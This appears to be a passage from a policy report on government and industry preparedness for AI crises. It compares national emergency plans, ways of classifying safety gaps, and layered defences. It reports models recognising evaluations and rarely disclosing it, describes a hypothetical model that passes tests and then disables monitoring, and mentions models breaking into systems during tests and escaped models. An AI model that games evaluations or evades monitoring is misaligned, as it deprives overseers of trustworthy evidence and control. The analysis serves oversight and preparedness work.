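Participants also found that specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning, and that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

An exercise can show that something is missing. If 15 senior officials look for an agreed threshold and none can name one, the country probably doesn't have one that would work in a crisis. But the exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, or that the country would cope if officials wrote a threshold down. The results also depend on the scenario. One about a state-backed developer was bound to raise the problem of national champions, and a disease outbreak would have exposed different gaps. AISI's involvement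 also calls for some caution, because the finding that governments need independent testers supports the case for institutes like AISI.

Crisis exercises help only if governments act on the lessons. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it. The National Audit Office found that the government had fully addressed eight of them by June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic. Cygnus also assumed that a severe outbreak was already widespread, so it did little to expose gaps in testing and contact tracing.

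### Four countries' plans

China has gone furthest in writing AI into its emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as needing monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues explain that Chinese emergency law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. A technical committee's September 2025 guidelines apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The severity levels could help with the problem that delayed RAND's participants.

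But including a risk on the list does not ensure the ability to manage it. Zhang and colleagues consider the mechanisms for reducing catastrophic risk in advance underdeveloped, and want regulators to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit to protections beforehand. Chinese officials have shown they can act quickly, at least on a visible product. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

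In the United States, different parts of the federal government work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House can reach AI companies directly through its task force and the September agreement with developers, which is covered in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, works with the power companies, hospitals and water suppliers that would suffer an attack. CISA was not on the task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without it. CISA has since given its staff guidance on telling senior officials about major risks and the agency's ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta,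 2026). In a fast-moving incident, somebody would have to connect the AI companies with the infrastructure operators.

Britain's AISI has the technical capacity that RAND's participants lacked, but Mengesha and colleagues found that nobody was in charge of working out what an AI crisis would require. The government has classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure, which does not get the same planning as a sudden emergency. Ministers could still use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, though no government has ever used that power.

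Australia relies on a general framework that gives each type of crisis a lead minister and agency. The September 2024 version covers cyber incidents but has no separate entry for AI. An AI-run attack on a bank would count as a cyber incident, but it is less obvious who would lead if an Australian data centre were running an escaped model that had not yet attacked anyone.

### The case for ordinary emergency plans

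Many emergency planners would say that these countries do not need a special plan for AI. A hospital needs its generator in a power cut whether the cause is a storm, a human hacker or an AI agent. General plans also get more practice, because floods and ordinary cyberattacks happen every year. Britain's experience with influenza is a warning against preparing too closely for one scenario, and a separate AI plan could repeat that mistake and add another committee.

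This argument is convincing for the consequences of an attack but weaker for the cause. Responders to a flood can mostly ignore what caused it, but if an AI agent is still breaking into new organisations, officials need to find out which model it is, where it is running and who can stop it, as well as repair the damage. General plans rarely include a night-time telephone number for an AI developer or cloud company, or specify who may judge whether the developer's account is true.

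General plans also assume that most of the country is unharmed and can help the rest. Suppose a national cyber team can support 20 organisations at a time and spends two weeks on each. If an agent breaks into 300, as in the kind of scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, the last will wait 28 weeks for help. More money for the general team would shorten this wait and would also help with attacks that don't involve AI.

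It is therefore sensible to have a general crisis plan with a short supplement for AI. The supplement would name the official in charge, set the escalation threshold, list contacts at developers and cloud companies, and identify the technical team that will check their reports. A few officials could write it in some weeks, but keeping it accurate would take regular calls and drills, because a contact list untested for a year is probably wrong.

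## Ways to organise a discussion of gaps

Preparedness gaps can be as different as an out-of-date contact list, an unreliable safety test and a vaguely worded law, so a discussion that covers them all needs some way to sort them. The choice of scheme affects which gaps people notice, which remedies they propose and whom they expect to act.

### Functions, stages and phases

The simplest scheme sorts gaps by what the missing protection would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses four functions: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society resilient to failures. The organisers added a separate heading for resilience, which the 2025 edition lacked, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention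 was not enough.

The main advantage of sorting gaps by function is that a heading with little under it is easy to notice. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, separates prevention from mitigation and places both along a line from developers to society at large. Sorted this way, most existing work is on prevention, while coordination between sectors and crisis management are underdeveloped. But sorting by function doesn't explain why a protection is missing. People also classify the same measure differently, since an incident report, for example, can help to detect one accident, respond to it and prevent the next. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, found that frameworks for reducing AI risk use inconsistent terms, so two lists may look different even when they describe the same gaps.

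A company may find it more natural to follow the stages of risk management. Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems this way: 10 in planning, 5 in identifying risks, 11 in analysing them, 4 in deciding whether they are acceptable and 9 in reducing them. Each stage uses the results of the one before, so this scheme helps staff trace a bad decision back to the mistake that caused it. It works less well for activities that span several stages. Ziosi and colleagues left out monitoring, record-keeping and communication to keep the work manageable. They also excluded security from their section on reducing risks, so the list omits much of what a company needs to stop someone stealing a model's weights.

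Gaps can also be sorted by when people need the protection. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Planners who think in phases are more likely to notice preparations that have to start early, such as keeping the logs that investigators will need if an incident occurs. But the phases do not fit harms that have no clear beginning, such as the gradual loss of clinicians' skills, or incidents that happen before deployment, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

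### Three causes

Ziosi and colleagues also sort their 39 problems by cause, which is more useful for choosing a remedy.

- **No scientific consensus (8 problems).** Experts do not know, or do not agree on, how to do something. For example, nobody has an agreed way to keep ability tests valid and reproducible as models improve.
- **Conflict with established practice (18 problems).** Developers do something that does not fit the methods of older safety-critical industries, or those methods do not fit AI. For example, engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies whose hazards they could list, and a frontier model has many hazards that nobody has thought of.
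- **Known practice not carried out (12 problems).** People broadly know what to do but have not done it. For example, outside assessors are often not independent of the companies that select and pay them.

The remaining problem, on foreseeing harms that appear only after other companies have built a model into their products, has no label.

Research grants can help supply missing science, which a law cannot do, but they achieve little if companies ignore methods that already work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so treating every gap as a research problem would be a mistake. How to classify a gap is still a matter of judgement, and a developer has an interest in describing a neglected practice as an unsolved scientific question because that makes the delay look reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues partly guard against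 this by also naming who should work on each problem, but they usually name three or four groups, and each can wait for the others to act.

### Scores for coverage

Coverage studies start from a list of risks and check which policies mention them. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations on 29 risks. A policy got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for including some measures against it and 3 for adding a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and societal risks got almost no attention, and only 2% of the 609 scores were 3s.

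Averaging policies' scores for each risk is a quick way to find subjects that policymakers have overlooked, but the average is a poor measure of protection. Suppose one strictly enforced law deals fully with a risk and scores 3, while the other 20 policies ignore it and score 0. The average is 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14. If all 21 policies mention another risk in their preambles but do nothing about it, each scores 1, so the average is 1 and that risk looks seven times better covered than the first.

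The scores also depend on the commitments in policies. Anthropic's safety policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. Anthropic can rewrite its policy at any time, and did so two months before Franklin published the scores.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring breadth and depth separately. It counts how many of 684 US federal documents on AI mention each of 24 risks and 14 sectors, and how many of those describe specific measures. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe any. The paper also compares these results with a survey of 272 experts, who considered finance and healthcare highly vulnerable. Both sectors received less attention in the documents than public administration and national security.

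Banks and hospitals may still be protected, because the collection mostly excludes general laws. A banking rule that applies to all software would not appear in it, while a bill that Congress never passed might. Hung and colleagues warn against reading low coverage as inadequate governance. In addition, an AI model classified the documents. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* uses the same classifications and reports that the model's results for "governance failure" are unusable because it misinterpreted the category.

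### Scenarios and the abilities they require

A coverage study can show that no document mentions an escaped model, but not whether officials could stop one. Mengesha and colleagues instead start with crisis scenarios, list the abilities a government would need, and rate each ability against each scenario.

A collection of scenarios assembled without a plan usually reflects what people were worried about at the time. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning, 12 concerned terrorism. To reduce this bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological misuse and cyber misuse. They gave each class three axes with two options each. For cyber misuse, the axes are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval.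 The researchers looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations in a class, preferring more severe scenarios when several fit. The resulting library has just under 30 scenarios. The researchers still had to choose the classes and axes, but readers can see those choices and object to them.

Each ability pairs an action with a target. For example, "contain × deployment" means cutting off a model that is already in service, and "contain × compute" means cutting off the computers it runs on. This format prevents vague entries such as "better AI governance", because a planner has to specify what officials would do and to what.

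For each ability, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates. Does the scenario create a need for this ability? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it? Raters then score effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. An effectiveness of 1 means the outcome is much the same as if the government did nothing, and 3 means the ability changes the course of the crisis. Side effects of 1 mean the action takes only money and effort, while 3 means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original risk.

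Timing can change a rating, because cutting off a model before it copies itself is much more useful than doing so afterwards. Raters therefore step through the scenario to find the earliest moment when the action is needed, a government acting in good faith would know to take it, and it could reach its target.

**Choosing what to build first.** The government then picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which each ability satisfies it.

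| Rule | An ability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | There is a need for it, effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are at most 2 |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness is 3 and side effects are at most 2 |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are 1 |
| No substitute | The response fails without it and effectiveness is at least 2 |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

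These rules set conditions instead of adding up points. Shutting down every data centre in a region might score 3 for effectiveness, but it would still fail the no-regret rule if it also scored 3 for side effects. Under a points system, the high effectiveness score could have offset the damage.

In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under almost every rule. If that held up in a full study, a government could start on both before its ministers had agreed how much risk to accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions satisfied in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for contain × deployment. This exception matters because a well-coordinated government may still fail if it cannot cut off the model. Coordination helps a little in almost any crisis, so a rule that counts scenarios with at least moderate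 benefits will tend to favour it.

Raters judged that governments could improvise only one of the abilities they assessed. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological misuse and 36% for cyber misuse. The difference is plausible because countries already have public health agencies and cybersecurity teams, but no country has much practice at containing a model.

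These results are only illustrative. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 abilities themselves, at most twice each, and the top two might not make the top ten of all 65. A complete study would need five ratings for each of about 1,800 pairs of abilities and scenarios, so a single rater would have to make more than 9,000 judgements. The team tried using language models as raters, but says that someone must first check them against experts.

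Even a complete study would only describe what governments need, and officials in each country would have to find out separately what their government already has. The method also gives every scenario equal weight, so adding five similar cyberattacks to the library would make cyber defences look more important. Weighting the scenarios by likelihood would fix this, but it would require the forecasts that the method is meant to avoid.

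### One model, six diagnoses

Each way of organising gaps gives a different account of what is missing if a model passes its safety tests because it recognises them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) expects such behaviour to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at concealing it.

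| Scheme | The gap | Proposed remedy | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Nobody detects how the model behaves outside tests | Monitor it in real use | The developer's monitoring team |
| Stage | Risk analysis produces a misleading result | Make the tests more realistic | The developer's testers and outside evaluators |
| Cause | Nobody knows how to correct a score for recognition | Pay for research | Research funders |
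| Phase | Investigators could not reconstruct what the model did | Keep secure logs from the first day of internal use | The developer's security team |
| Coverage | Few policies mention models that hide their behaviour | Add a legal duty to check for it | Legislators |
| Scenario and ability | Officials cannot contain a model that everyone thought was safe | Arrange contacts and legal powers in advance | The government's lead agency |

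All six remedies could help, but some are much closer to being usable than others. Developers can start keeping better logs now, but nobody knows how to build tests that models cannot recognise as tests, so legislatures cannot usefully require them yet.

Even sorting by cause does not produce a single answer. The lack of a method for correcting scores is a scientific problem. There is also a conflict with established practice, because safety inspectors usually assume a product works the same way whether or not they are watching. Developers also do not always follow known practice. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in developers' tests, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave none. A regulator could require the margin without waiting for the research.

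The car industry has had a similar problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. In 2014 researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without needing a test the cars could not recognise. This is a good argument for monitoring models in real use. But a car pollutes on every journey, while a model might behave well for months and then do serious damage once. Monitoring would have to catch that one occasion, and if it failed, containment would be the only safeguard left. For this case, the best order is probably to demand the safety margin and the logs immediately, start the research, and prepare for containment in case both fail.

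### Why counting gaps is misleading

The number of gaps a country or company has closed is a poor measure of safety, because some gaps share a cause and some protections work only in combination.

Suppose a developer has three layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the multiplication rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the share of attacks that get past all three:

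0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the layers share one cause of failure, so that any attack that beats one beats them all, 10% of attacks get through. The difference between this case and independent failure grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail at once one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if they always fail together.

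Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a share *s* of attacks exploits a weakness common to every layer, and the layers fail independently against the rest. If each layer still misses 10% of all attacks, it must miss a fraction *q* = (0.1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) of the other attacks. With *n* layers, the share of all attacks that gets through is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ.

| Attacks that exploit the shared weakness | Get past three layers | Get past four layers |
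|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a shared weakness affects 1% of attacks, the three layers let through more than ten times as many attacks as they would if they failed independently. Adding a fourth layer and removing the shared weakness would each close one gap on a list. But the fourth layer would reduce successful attacks by only about 6%, while removing the weakness, so that the affected attacks did no better than the others, would reduce them by 93%.

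When developers use AI to check AI, the two systems are likely to share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, many of which failed in the same way. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques and tentatively concluded that many could fail under the same conditions. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons.

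A developer might count its own test, an outside evaluator's test and a regulator's review of both reports as three layers of protection. All three fail if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Screening by a DNA supplier doesn't have this weakness, because the supplier checks the order regardless of how the model behaved in tests.

The opposite problem arises when a response needs several abilities at once. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the response would work 28% of the time. If a government perfected 11 and lacked the twelfth, the response would fail, even though the government could report that it had closed 92% of its gaps.

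Counts also depend on where people have looked. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a subject may have few listed open problems because researchers do not yet understand it well enough to describe them. Their list of only four problems in deciding whether risks are acceptable therefore does not show that companies do this well.

### How to state a gap

Any claim about preparedness should specify who lacks what, in which scenario and by when. A claim about a gap should also give the evidence, the cause, an owner and a test of when the gap is closed. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the experts surveyed held developers, regulators and standards bodies mainly responsible for reducing AI risks, but thought the general public was most likely to suffer the consequences. So the people who would gain most from closing a gap often cannot close it themselves.

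The example below describes the recognised test twice. The details of the good version are invented, apart from the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Stated well | Stated badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Who lacks what** | The outside evaluators of a developer's next model have no tests that it would mistake for real work | The world lacks reliable evaluations |
| **Scenario** | The model passes every test, then disables monitoring software while writing code inside the company | Misaligned AI |
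| **By when** | Before staff first use the model to write code | Urgently |
| **Evidence** | Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80% of evaluations and disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions | Experts are increasingly concerned |
| **Cause** | Known practice not carried out: the developer has records of real coding tasks but does not share them | Too little attention to safety |
| **Owner** | The developer's head of security, who must supply the records | All stakeholders |
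| **Closed when** | The evaluators have run 3,000 of these tasks, found no sign in the model's internal activity that it recognised a test, and seen no attempt to disable monitoring | Evaluations are trustworthy |

The bad version is hard to disagree with, but nobody could use it to plan work. Naming "all stakeholders" lets each one wait for the others to act, and the condition for closing the gap only restates the problem.

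Mengesha proposes a public registry that would make it harder to avoid assigning responsibility for gaps. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. They might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. Companies may resist because precise promises limit their freedom to change course later.

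Describing a gap precisely also exposes weaknesses in the proposed remedy. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%. If the model did 10,000 coding tasks a day, that could mean ten daily attempts to disable monitoring, so the owner might need a stricter condition or a second protection that fails for different reasons. If the evaluators instead found that the model behaves just as well when it does not recognise a test, the developer could remove the gap from its list and spend the money on another one.
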